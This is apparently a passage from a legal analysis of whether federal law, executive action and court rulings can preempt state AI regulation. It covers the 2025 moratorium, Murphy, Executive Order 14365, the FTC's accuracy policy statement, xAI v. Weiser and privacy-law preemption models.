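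Justice Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Alito, found the case much closer. The purpose of the trucking statute mainly persuaded him, which was to free the industry from economic regulation, not safety rules. Federal law did little to make brokers choose safe carriers, and he doubted that Congress had used such indirect language to leave brokers in a "black hole" with no meaningful safety regulation. The same reasoning would help a state defend an audit rule for hiring software against an ambiguous AI preemption clause, if no federal rule required an audit. It would help little against a moratorium whose text plainly suspended such rules.

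An exception can permit a harsher penalty than the one Congress prohibited. The federal immigration statute of 1986 bars states from punishing employers who hire people who lack permission to work, "other than through licensing and similar laws". Arizona relied on that exception in 2007 to let its courts suspend offending employers' business licences and revoke them permanently after a second violation. It counted articles of incorporation as a licence.

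In *Chamber of Commerce v. Whiting* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld the Arizona law 5–3. Chief Justice Roberts relied on the plain meaning of "licensing". Justice Breyer argued in dissent that Congress had meant only specialised licences, such as those for agencies that supply farm workers. Otherwise, he reasoned, a state that could not fine an employer could still put it out of business. Breyer's reading fits Congress's aims better, but it requires a limit that the text does not contain. A licensing exception in an AI statute would be especially valuable for insurance laws, since states already license insurers. After *Whiting*, a state might also use the exception to enforce hiring rules against ordinary employers.

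Other exceptions are much narrower than they appear. In *Gustafson v. Springfield, Inc* (2025), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania applied a 2005 federal statute that bars most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over criminal or unlawful misuse of their products. A 14-year-old had found a handgun with its magazine removed, believed it was unloaded and pulled the trigger, killing 13-year-old J.R. Gustafson. J.R.'s parents sued the manufacturer and the shop, relying on the statute's exception for defective products.

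That exception excludes shootings caused by a deliberate act that is also a crime. The boy had pulled the trigger on purpose, and a juvenile court had found him responsible for involuntary manslaughter, so the court dismissed the parents' case. In the 2025 Senate compromise, the undue-burden condition would have similarly limited the exception for likeness laws.

### The presumption against preemption after *Franklin*

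*Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016) is the main reason to doubt that the presumption against preemption would help states under an AI statute. Puerto Rico's public utilities were deep in debt but could not file under federal bankruptcy law, so the island passed its own restructuring law. The federal code barred states from imposing restructuring plans on creditors who had not agreed to them. Puerto Rico argued that this bar should not apply to a place that could not use the federal process.

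Justice Thomas, writing for a 5–2 majority, held that the bar applied. Because the statute contained an express preemption clause, the Court looked to its plain wording and did not invoke "any presumption against pre-emption". The majority enforced the clause even though this left the utilities with no legal way to restructure their debts until Congress passed a rescue law later that month.

States can argue that *Franklin* concerned bankruptcy, a subject with a long federal history. They can also argue that one sentence in it did not overrule earlier cases such as *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), which applied the presumption to an express preemption clause on medical devices. Companies answer that the sentence makes no exception for subjects that states have traditionally regulated. The federal appeals courts described earlier disagree over the same questions.

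In *Gustafson*, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania set out the presumption against preemption from *Medtronic*, then quoted *Whiting* and *Franklin* on giving priority to a statute's plain wording. Bexis (2025), a lawyer who writes about drug and device litigation from the defence side and co-wrote a brief in the case, read the decision as recognising the presumption's "demise". That reading suits the companies such lawyers represent, but recent U.S. Supreme Court practice gives it some support. Barrett did not mention the presumption in her *Montgomery* opinion, even though the state-law claim won.

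The presumption would matter most if judges found two equally good readings of "specifically regulating" in section 121, because it would require them to choose the one that preserved more state law. Without it, the sponsors' list of laws they meant to displace might persuade judges to choose the other reading.

### Whether Congress can ban state AI laws without regulating AI

In all these cases, the courts assumed that Congress could validly preempt the state law at issue. The 2025 moratorium raised doubts about that assumption because it came with no federal rules. The leading precedent is *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), a Supreme Court case about sports betting.

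A 1992 federal statute forbade most states to "authorize" betting on sports, but did not make such betting a federal crime. In 2014 New Jersey repealed its bans on sports betting at racetracks and Atlantic City casinos. The sports leagues sued, arguing that this selective repeal amounted to authorising the bets. They accepted that states could change their betting bans in some other ways. Seven justices adopted New Jersey's broader reading, under which any full or partial repeal of a ban counted as authorising. They held the provision unconstitutional because it required state legislatures to keep particular laws, and added that the leagues' narrower reading would not have saved it.

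The leagues defended the statute as ordinary preemption. The Supreme Court answered that a preemption provision must rest on a power the Constitution gives Congress, such as the power over interstate commerce, and must be best read as regulating private actors, not states. The betting provision did not meet the second requirement because it gave private bookmakers no federal right and placed no federal restriction on them. According to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*, the ruling slightly narrowed Congress's power to preempt.

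Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) makes the best case that the AI moratorium would have failed the same test. The moratorium's text addressed only states and did not purport to regulate private conduct. The airline statute also addresses states, but it is part of an extensive federal scheme for aviation, so the Court could read it as giving airlines a right to set fares under federal supervision. No comparable scheme exists for AI. Just Security argues that if a ban on state laws created a private right simply because companies benefited from it, there would be no difference between preempting state law and commanding the states.

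Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, also objects that the moratorium would have displaced state laws whether or not they conflicted with federal law. This objection is weaker, because express preemption never requires a conflict. In *Morales*, Texas's advertising rules were preempted because they fell within the preemption clause, even though they contradicted no federal advertising rule.

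In *Moratoria After Murphy*, Riggs makes the strongest case that a bare moratorium would be constitutional, though Riggs thinks it would be bad policy. On this view, it matters little that the moratorium was phrased as an order to states, since many valid preemption clauses are phrased the same way. Riggs adds that the Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause for lack of a federal regulatory scheme. If Congress preempted state drug labelling rules and imposed federal ones, then repealed only the federal ones, it would be odd to say that the repeal had turned a valid clause into an unconstitutional order to the states.

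On this account, the private right is a right not to be subject to certain kinds of state law. The airline statute already works this way. It protects airlines from state laws about fares, but they still can't do whatever they like with fares, because a state can enforce the contracts they make. Riggs suggests that Congress could remove most of the doubt by providing that no person is liable under state AI laws passed after a certain date.

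The federal gun statute is a useful test because it bars state lawsuits without creating a federal claim for victims. The Pennsylvania court upheld it in *Gustafson*. When J.R.'s parents asked the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the case, the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2025) argued that Congress had "merely limited which exercises of state authority may take effect". The brief added that every appellate court to consider the statute's constitutionality had upheld it. Opponents of a moratorium can fairly reply that the gun statute expressly protects named private businesses, which federal law regulates in many other ways.

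Riggs has the better argument about state laws that bind private companies. The betting statute failed because it forced states to keep restrictions on private people, so nobody could describe it as giving those people freedom. An AI moratorium would instead lift state restrictions on developers and the businesses that use their products. The 2025 text was riskier than an express grant of immunity would have been, but a court could probably have read it as protecting private parties.

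The defence is weaker for laws that bind only the state itself. Goodman (2025), in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*, gives the example of a Texas bill requiring state agencies to disclose when they use AI to deal with the public. If Congress suspended that law, it would free no private company from a duty and would only tell Texas how to run its own agencies, which is close to what *Murphy* forbids. An exemption for a state's own use of AI, like the one the White House proposed in 2026, would avoid most of this problem.

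Goodman also questions whether Congress's power over interstate commerce extends to a Tennessee company that makes AI products for Tennessee schools. The House text covered only systems "entered into interstate commerce", so the government could have answered this objection in many cases. The Supreme Court has not settled how far the power extends. At the *Montgomery* argument, someone asked where Congress got the authority to preempt state rules on purely local freight, but the Court left the question open because the provision preempting those rules was not before it.

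Section 121 is safer from legal challenge than the moratorium because it would accompany federal duties on frontier developers. It would also protect small developers that owed none of those duties, but nothing in *Murphy* requires a federal rule for every company that benefits from preemption. If the decision did require one, that part of section 121 would be open to challenge.

### How the current justices vote

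Even a valid and reasonably clear preemption clause needs five votes at the Supreme Court. In an April 2026 post on The Volokh Conspiracy, *Justice Thomas Assigns Himself A Majority Opinion*, the law professor Josh Blackman warned against assuming that conservative justices favour preemption. The Court had just ruled 6 to 3 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* that federal law did not preempt a negligence claim against a military contractor. Blackman counted Thomas and Gorsuch as sceptics of preemption and Roberts, Alito and Kavanaugh as supporters, and was unsure about Barrett. In May, he titled another post "The Antipreemption Court".

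The label fit the two decisions issued by the middle of that month, but not *Monsanto v. Durnell*. In that case, the Court ruled 7 to 2 on June 25 that the federal pesticide statute preempted claims that Roundup weedkiller should have carried a cancer warning. Blackman had suggested in April that Monsanto might struggle to find five votes.

| Justices | *Hencely*, April | *Montgomery*, May | *Monsanto*, June |
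|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Jackson | Against preemption | Against | Against |
| Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett | Against preemption | Against | For |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh | For preemption | Against | For |

Only Gorsuch and Jackson voted against preemption every time. The four justices in the middle row decided the outcome in both divided cases, and the statutory text explains their votes better than general hostility to preemption does. No express preemption clause covered the claim in *Hencely*, and an exception covered the claim in *Montgomery*. The pesticide statute, by contrast, forbids state labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, as quoted in the Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation's *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*.

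Even with that wording, the dissenters thought the state duty ran parallel to the federal one and so did not differ from it, as The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) explains. Still, the law firm Wachtell Lipton was probably right to call *Monsanto* and *Montgomery* complementary in its review of the term, *Wachtell Lipton Discusses the Supreme Court’s Business Docket for October Term 2025*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, because both majorities relied mainly on the words Congress had used.

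Three cases are a small sample, and a dispute over a military contractor in wartime may not predict much about software. But the pattern suggests that an AI company with a clear express clause could win over the four justices in the middle, while one relying only on a general federal policy favouring AI would probably struggle. A state whose law clearly fell within an exception could win all nine votes, as Montgomery did.

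The justices might vote differently if an agency, rather than Congress, preempted state law. The Regulatory Review's *The Next Front for Reigning in Regulatory Preemption* (2026) predicts that Roberts, Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh would largely end preemption by regulations that Congress has not clearly authorised. The prediction comes from an advocate, but Roberts dissented in 2007 when the Court allowed this kind of preemption for banks.

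According to Dykema's *Last Month at the Supreme Court* (2026), the same nine justices were due to return in October 2026, despite reports that Alito would retire. They have agreed to decide in *Suncor v. Boulder County* whether federal law preempts state lawsuits against energy companies over climate change. That case should show more clearly how the four justices in the middle treat preemption arguments that do not rest on an express clause.

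## What the executive branch can do without a statute

After Congress rejected the 2025 moratorium, the Trump administration turned to powers it already had. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Order 14365, Federal Register, 2025) lists three objections to state AI laws: that differing rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups; that some laws make companies embed ideological bias in their models; and that some regulate conduct in other states.

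The order singles out only one law, Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024. It required companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The order warns that the law "may even force AI models to produce false results".

### Lawsuits, a list and broadband money

The order told the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The task force could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. It appears to have made one court filing against a state AI law so far, when it intervened in a case that xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, had already brought against Colorado.

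In November the department formed another AI task force with a different purpose. According to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026), it coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and serves as the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force.

The Commerce Department was supposed to identify state laws for the task force to challenge. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* explains that Commerce would publish a list of "onerous" laws, particularly those that make models alter truthful outputs or that compel disclosures in possible violation of the First Amendment, and could then refer them to the task force. The list was due by March 11, 2026. Butzel's *Department of Commerce Report on State Artificial Intelligence Laws* (2026) advised companies to expect the list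 to guide lawsuits and legislative proposals.

It is unclear whether Commerce ever published the list. The Justice Department did not need the list to act against Colorado, whose law the order had already named. But the order's main funding condition depends on it. According to JD Supra's *Trump Executive Order targets “Excessive” state AI laws*, Commerce must make the listed states ineligible for remaining federal broadband grants "to the maximum extent permitted by federal law".

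Those grants come from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet to places without it. The order covers only the money left over after states have paid for building networks. In June 2026 the head of the Commerce Department agency that runs the program told a House subcommittee that guidance on about $20 billion would come "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026).

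In early September the agency issued partial guidance, saying that some of the remaining money, by then estimated at $21 billion, would go to homes and businesses that still lacked service but had not been eligible for the previous year's bidding. A day later it said further guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). It is still unclear whether the final terms will exclude any state because of its AI laws. The delay puts some pressure on legislatures, since a state considering an AI bill cannot tell how much federal money it might lose by passing it.

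If Commerce refused a state its share of BEAD money, the state would have a strong case in court. The Supreme Court requires Congress to state the conditions on a grant clearly and to relate them to the purpose of the spending. An agency can add conditions only if a statute lets it, and the 2021 statute does not mention AI laws. The administration argues that a patchwork of AI rules threatens the networks BEAD pays for, but this argument is weak because a rule on hiring software has little to do with laying cable in rural areas.

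The order also told every federal agency to review its discretionary grants. Agencies were to consider making grants conditional on states not passing conflicting AI laws, or agreeing not to enforce existing ones while they receive the money. The same legal limits apply to those grants. The order separately directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard.

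### The FTC's theory of deceptive compliance

The order gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) the assignment closest to preemption. The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and it had to explain how Section 5 preempts state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. It missed its March deadline and released a proposed policy statement on July 1. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* points out that Colorado had by then repealed the law that prompted the instruction.

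In its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies tell users, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best answer they can, and that users rely on this. In its view, a company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal deceives those users, even when it is trying to comply with state law. A state law that requires such steering would therefore conflict with Section 5. In announcing the proposal, the FTC described such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

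The proposal uses Colorado's revised law as its main example. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the concern is that the law may still make AI companies liable for discrimination that results from how customers use their products, so a developer might quietly adjust its model's outputs to reduce that risk.

The FTC accepts that a company can avoid deceiving anyone by disclosing what its model is meant to do, provided the disclosure is prominent and lasting. A developer could adjust a hiring model so that it stops screening out older applicants, tell its customers clearly, and obey both laws, so there is no impossibility conflict. Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC might instead argue obstacle conflict, because state laws push developers to make changes that are hard to disclose fully. This argument is weak because Section 5 exists to keep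 businesses honest with consumers, and a developer that discloses an adjustment is being honest.

It is also doubtful that preventing discrimination makes a model less accurate. In a joint comment filed by the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), 21 attorneys general, including Colorado's, argued that training data contain biases and that correcting them can improve a model's results. They cited a company that paid $365,000 to settle federal charges after its software rejected applicants above a certain age. They argued that a vendor selling such a tool for lawful hiring could itself be deceiving its customers. Most employers would presumably agree, since they expect hiring software to comply with the law.

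The FTC has a better case against a general chatbot that secretly changes its answers to factual questions for ideological reasons, one of the agency's examples. But Colorado's statutes concern decisions about people's jobs, loans and homes.

The proposal also lacks legal force. The attorneys general quote the FTC's concession that its statute "does not expressly preempt state law", and add that the agency cannot do so through a policy statement. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, made the same objection and argued that the First Amendment bars the FTC from judging which AI outputs are accurate enough. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant quoted in the Denver weekly Westword, described the statement's effect as "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption". The FTC had not issued a final version by early December.

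That pressure could still change what companies do. Arnold & Porter warns that the policy would put developers at risk of enforcement, along with businesses that fine-tune or deploy other companies' models. If a state requires a company to reduce bias and a federal agency is suspicious of bias reduction, the company has good reason to ask the state to drop the requirement.

### Preemption without a statute after *Hencely*

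Companies sometimes argue that a strong federal interest can displace state law even when no statute or regulation does so. The Supreme Court's April 22, 2026 decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* makes that argument much harder to make. In 2016 a suicide bomber attacked Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan where he worked for a Fluor subcontractor. Winston Hencely, a soldier badly wounded in the attack, sued Fluor under South Carolina law for failing to supervise the bomber. The lower courts ruled that the federal interest in military operations preempted his claims, but the Supreme Court let them proceed.

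Fluor had unusually good grounds for claiming a federal interest. The Constitution gives the national government control over war, and Congress has kept the United States itself immune from suits over combat activities. Fluor also relied on *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which protects contractors that build equipment to the government's precise specifications. But the military had neither ordered nor approved the failures that Hencely alleged, so holding Fluor liable for them would not contradict a federal decision.

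Federal control over a war zone could not defeat an ordinary negligence claim, and an AI company relying on Executive Order 14365 would have a weaker argument. States have long regulated employers and insurers, and the president's preference for light regulation does not require any company to do something that state law forbids. A general policy of American leadership in AI is therefore unlikely to defeat a state statute.

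*Boyle* may give federal contractors a narrow argument against state AI requirements. An earlier executive order, 14319, bars federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", as quoted by Arnold & Porter. If a contract under that policy required one version of a model and a state law required another, the developer could argue that the contract prevails. That argument would not apply when the developer sells the same model to a private employer.

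Presidents have also displaced state law through diplomacy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court held that California could not make insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust, because the requirement interfered with agreements the president had made with foreign governments. But in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court held that a presidential memorandum could not override Texas's rules of criminal procedure, even to carry out a judgment of the International Court of Justice. Executive Order 14365 resembles the memorandum more than the agreements, since it sets domestic policy and does not carry out an agreement with another country.

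### The constitutional claims in *xAI v. Weiser*

These difficulties help explain why the main lawsuit against a state AI law does not rely on preemption. On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court to stop the state from enforcing SB 24-205 against the company. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six claims under the First Amendment, equal protection, due process and the Commerce Clause.

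The United States asked to join the lawsuit on xAI's side on April 24, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted the request the same day. He did so because, under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a court must let the federal government join an equal-protection case once the Attorney General certifies that the case is of general public importance. That rule may explain why the federal complaint concentrates on equal protection.

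**Equal protection.** Colorado's SB 24-205 defined algorithmic discrimination to exclude using AI to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination." xAI argued that this exemption wrote discrimination into law. The federal complaint also argued that a company facing liability for unequal outcomes will adjust its system by race or sex until the disparities disappear.

The attack on the exemption has some force, because the Supreme Court has become very hostile to racial preferences since it struck down race-conscious university admissions in 2023. Colorado could answer that the exemption allowed such programmes but didn't require them. The federal government's broader argument goes too far. For decades, federal employment law has allowed claims over hiring practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group without a good business reason, and employers respond by checking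 their results for disparities. If that incentive made Colorado's law unconstitutional, part of the Civil Rights Act could be challenged on the same grounds.

**The First Amendment.** xAI also argued that the law made developers abandon the search for objective truth and promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. This argument depends on a model's outputs being the developer's speech, which is plausible for a chatbot's answer to a political question but much less so for a score that an employer uses to reject an applicant. Bans on discrimination regulate the rejection, and an employer cannot escape them by expressing its decision in words or numbers.

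Duties to publish information are more open to legal challenge because they require a company to speak. Courts usually let states require plain factual disclosures in commerce. They are less tolerant when a state makes a company take a position on a disputed question, and whether a model is "discriminatory" could be such a question. Requiring a company to report test results is therefore less legally risky than requiring it to describe its own product as biased.

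The vagueness claim rests on the Due Process Clause, which requires a law to tell people clearly enough what it forbids. A developer might reasonably wonder how much testing counts as "reasonable care" against discrimination by a customer it has never met. But courts routinely apply a duty of reasonable care in negligence cases, and Colorado's attorney general could write rules specifying the details. The claim was better suited to delaying enforcement until such rules existed than to striking down the whole statute.

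The **dormant Commerce Clause** is a limit on state law that courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce. It bars states from discriminating against businesses from other states or burdening trade between states too heavily, even when Congress has done nothing. The executive order's complaint about laws that regulate beyond a state's borders is, in legal terms, a dormant Commerce Clause argument.

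*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) greatly weakened that complaint. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so the ban in effect set rules for farmers in states like Iowa. Every justice agreed that such effects do not automatically make a state law invalid. By 5 to 4, the Supreme Court also rejected the producers' claim that the ban's burden on interstate trade clearly outweighed California's interests.

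SB 24-205 looks safer than the pork law in one respect, because it treated Colorado and out-of-state developers alike and covered companies doing business in Colorado. The pork producers argued that they would have to change their entire production to sell in one state, and they lost. A developer that trains a single model for the whole country could make much the same argument.

The claim has some chance of success. Three of the five justices in the *Ross* majority thought judges could not weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral concerns, but the other six justices left open the possibility of weighing burdens against benefits in future cases. An AI company would need evidence that a particular duty disrupts interstate trade, and counting differing state laws would not show that. A notice shown only to Colorado applicants would be especially hard to challenge, because the company could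 leave its product unchanged elsewhere.

### The stay and Colorado's replacement law

No judge has ruled on any of these claims in the Colorado case. On the day the United States intervened, the parties asked the court to suspend the proceedings, and Weiser agreed not to enforce the law in the meantime. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved the arrangement on April 27.

The order gives companies broad protection. It bars Weiser from opening investigations or bringing enforcement actions over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. The bar protects other companies as well as xAI, although xAI had sought protection only for itself. It also covers any law that replaced SB 24-205 during the same legislative session. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to request the injunction.

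LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reported that Colorado repealed SB 24-205 on May 14 and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law imposes lighter duties, mainly to inform the people affected. According to Tech Policy Press, it also makes existing federal and state civil rights laws the standard for judging bias. That removes much of the basis for the equal-protection claim, and xAI would probably have to amend its complaint to challenge what remains.

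The case has barely moved since. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket, which runs to November 16, shows only a lawyer's withdrawal in early October, with no injunction request or amended complaint. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that Weiser's office had scheduled a hearing on proposed rules for October 26.

SB 26-189 could therefore take effect in January while the attorney general remains unable to enforce it. If Colorado adopted its rules on December 15, for example, xAI would have until January 12 to file its motion, and the court would then need time to hear both sides and decide. Under the order's wording, the attorney general could not later pursue violations from the period when enforcement was blocked. Colorado can trigger xAI's filing deadline by finishing its rules, but it cannot control how long the judge takes.

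### Why Colorado repealed its law

The dates make it look as if federal pressure led the legislature to replace SB 24-205. The president criticised the law in December, the Justice Department joined a suit against it in April, and the replacement passed less than three weeks later.

Colorado's leaders had doubts about the state's AI law from the start. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 with a public letter asking legislators to improve it before it took effect. He objected that the law judged AI systems by their results regardless of intent, and the Justice Department made a similar complaint two years later. Polis also said a federal rule would be better than a patchwork of state ones. In June 2024, Polis, Weiser and the bill's main Senate sponsor promised revisions.

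In a special session in August 2025, more than three months before the executive order, Colorado legislators failed to agree on a rewrite of the law and postponed it from February to June 30, 2026. In March 2026, several weeks before xAI sued, a working group convened by Polis proposed repealing and replacing the law. The April stay also anticipated a new statute.

Colorado would probably have weakened or delayed the law again even without the lawsuit, because the new effective date was approaching, businesses were lobbying against the law, and the governor wanted it changed. Federal pressure may have hurried the legislature and weakened those who wanted to keep stricter duties, but the order of events does not suggest that it was the main cause.

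The stay is better evidence of what litigation achieved, because doubts about SB 24-205 do not explain why Weiser also promised not to enforce its replacement. But Colorado gave up little when he made the promise, because SB 24-205 had not yet taken effect, legislators were about to replace it, and the attorney general would need time to write rules for the new law. Colorado will give up more after January 1 if the court still has not ruled.

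Other states have gone ahead with AI laws despite the same federal threats. Mills reports that Connecticut's CART Act, which began to apply on October 1, requires employers to disclose in mass layoff notices whether AI played a part. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools while xAI challenges it, and xAI has appealed.

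Federal pressure might still influence which laws states attempt next. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports a prediction that the legal fight will push legislators towards narrower subjects with bipartisan support, such as deepfakes, children's safety and companion chatbots. But most of the AI laws states passed in 2025 were already narrow, and nearly all of them passed before the president signed the order.

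## What privacy law shows about floors, ceilings and lists

Since 1970, Congress has written preemption clauses into personal-data laws, using several designs that AI bills could copy. The health-privacy rules set a floor. The credit-reporting statute lists subjects that states may not regulate, and the spam statute sets a ceiling with an exception for laws against deception. The children's privacy statute bars only "inconsistent" state law. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the scope of any of these clauses, so guidance comes mainly from lower courts.

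### The health-privacy floor

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) led to federal rules on how hospitals, doctors and health insurers handle medical records. Those rules preempt a state law only if it is "contrary" to them, meaning that it is impossible to comply with both or that the state law is an obstacle to the federal law's purposes. Even a contrary state law survives if it protects the privacy of health information and is "more stringent" than the federal rule.

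The regulations define "more stringent" from the patient's point of view. For example, a state law qualifies if it forbids a disclosure that the federal rules allow or gives patients more access to their own records. Courts compare individual provisions, so a state can keep a strict rule on HIV test results even if its other rules are weak. Congress could require the same method for the FRONTIER Act's new floor.

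HIPAA's floor has preempted some state laws. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down a Florida law that made nursing homes release a dead resident's records to a spouse and certain others who asked, because HIPAA protected those records better. By contrast, Connecticut's highest court ruled in 2014 that a patient could sue a clinic for negligence after it released her records in response to a subpoena, although HIPAA itself gives patients no right to sue.

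This test is easier to apply to medical records than it would be to AI, because judges can usually tell which of two rules keeps a record more private. But an employer that wants to check its hiring software for racial bias needs data on applicants' race, which a privacy rule might forbid it to collect. A judge deciding whether that rule protected applicants better than a rule requiring bias checks would have to choose between privacy and fairness.

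### The credit-reporting list

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) regulates the reports that lenders, insurers and employers use to judge people. When it was enacted in 1970, it preempted only inconsistent state laws. In 1996 Congress kept that general rule but barred the states from regulating a list of subjects.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) recounts in *Fair Credit Reporting Act; Preemption of State Laws* (CFPB, 2025) that the bar was originally temporary and that states could have passed more protective laws from 2004. One member of Congress expected them to "step in once again and do the job" if federal law had failed consumers by then. But Congress made the bar permanent in 2003, as it later did with the ban on internet taxes. This is another reason to doubt that the three-year limit in the Great American AI Act would hold, although the credit-reporting duties,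 unlike those in the draft AI act, had no expiry date.

One of the listed subjects is "the exchange of information among persons affiliated by common ownership" or corporate control. In 2003 California required financial companies to notify customers every year before sharing their personal information with affiliates, and to let them refuse. Banking groups sued, and in *American Bankers Association v. Gould* (2005) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the FCRA preempted at least part of this rule. But it limited "information" to the kind found in consumer reports, meaning facts about a person's finances, character or way of life that companies use to decide eligibility for credit, insurance or a job. California therefore lost control over how affiliates share the data most likely to affect those decisions.

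The trial judge then blocked the whole rule, because a single phrase covered all personal financial information, with no separate wording for the part that survived preemption. The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision 2 to 1 in *American Bankers Association v. Lockyer* (2008). California law lets judges narrow a statute if the legislature would have preferred the narrower version to none. The majority concluded that it would have, so Californians could still stop affiliates from sharing information outside the federal definition.

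The majority relied partly on the statute's severability clause, which kept the rest of the statute in force if federal law preempted any "phrase, clause, sentence, or provision". Judge Wallace objected in dissent that this clause let judges strike words but not keep them with a new meaning. He also thought that judges should not revise a fiercely negotiated compromise. His textual point is reasonable, and legislatures can easily address it by adding that preempted *applications* of a law are severable. A state AI law that puts the same duty on developers and deployers needs such wording, since section 121 of the Great American AI Act might preempt the duty only for developers.

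Another item on the list, which caused a longer dispute, bars state requirements "with respect to any subject matter regulated under" a section of the FCRA "relating to information contained in consumer reports". In 2019 Maine barred credit bureaus from reporting a medical debt until 180 days after the first missed payment. It also required them to investigate a debt if the consumer documented that it resulted from economic abuse, such as a partner using her credit through coercion, and to remove the debt if the investigation confirmed this. The Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), which represents the credit bureaus, argued that the FCRA preempted both laws because they concerned the contents of reports.

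The First Circuit rejected that argument in *Consumer Data Industry Association v. Frey* (2022). The federal section mainly limits how long old information can stay on a report, so the court asked whether Maine was regulating the specific matters Congress had addressed in that section. If every law about the contents of reports were preempted, Congress would have had no reason to refer to a particular section. The court contrasted this wording with that of the airline statute, whose "relating to" clause covers a whole subject.

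On remand, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine ruled that federal law preempted very little of Maine's legislation (*Consumer Data Industry Association v. Frey*, 2024). It preempted the 180-day delay only for veterans' medical debts reported by nationwide bureaus, because Congress had regulated those debts. Federal procedures displaced the economic-abuse law only where identity theft was the sole abuse alleged.

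### The CFPB's change of position

In 2022 the CFPB issued an interpretive rule that adopted the same narrow reading. It withdrew that rule in May 2025 and in October called it "manifestly wrong". The bureau now thinks the list preempts state laws across broad areas of credit reporting, including any law on what a report may contain. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *What CFPB’s Recent FCRA Preemption Guidance Gets Wrong*, 15 states prohibit reporting medical debt, and the new rule is meant to support challenges to those laws.

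The bureau argues that the First Circuit's reading makes the words "relating to information contained in consumer reports" superfluous. It also notes that those words repeat the federal section's title, and treats this as proof that they define the preempted subject. The repetition fits the First Circuit's reading at least as well, because Congress often adds a section's title after its number just to remind readers what the section covers.

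The CFPB has a better argument about medical debt. Everyone agrees that a state cannot change the federal seven-year limit on old negative information. The bureau reasons that it would be odd to stop a state from limiting medical debt to one day on a report while letting it ban such debt altogether. But this argument would justify preempting only bans on particular kinds of information. It does not show that Congress barred all state regulation of report contents.

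Courts owe the bureau's new view little deference. The bureau concedes that its rule lacks "the force or effect of law". In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Goodwin's *CFPB Issues Rule That FCRA Preempts State Measures Barring Medical Debt* (2025) predicts that this decision will limit the rule's value in court. Judges may still adopt an agency's reasoning if it persuades them, but they give less weight to an agency that has contradicted itself. A lawyer quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Trump administration undercuts state bans on medical debt in consumer credit reports* criticizes the bureau's reversal on that ground.

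The law is still unsettled. The bureau acknowledges that the First, Second and Ninth Circuits have read the list narrowly, and it cites other appeals courts that took a wider view. According to Brownstein's *Federal Court Vacates CFPB’s Medical Debt Rule, Finds FCRA Preempts State Laws*, a federal court in Texas wrote in 2025 that states cannot prohibit what the FCRA explicitly permits, although the case concerned a federal rule on medical debt. The Supreme Court could have settled the question in *Frey* but declined to hear the case in February 2023, according to CDIA.

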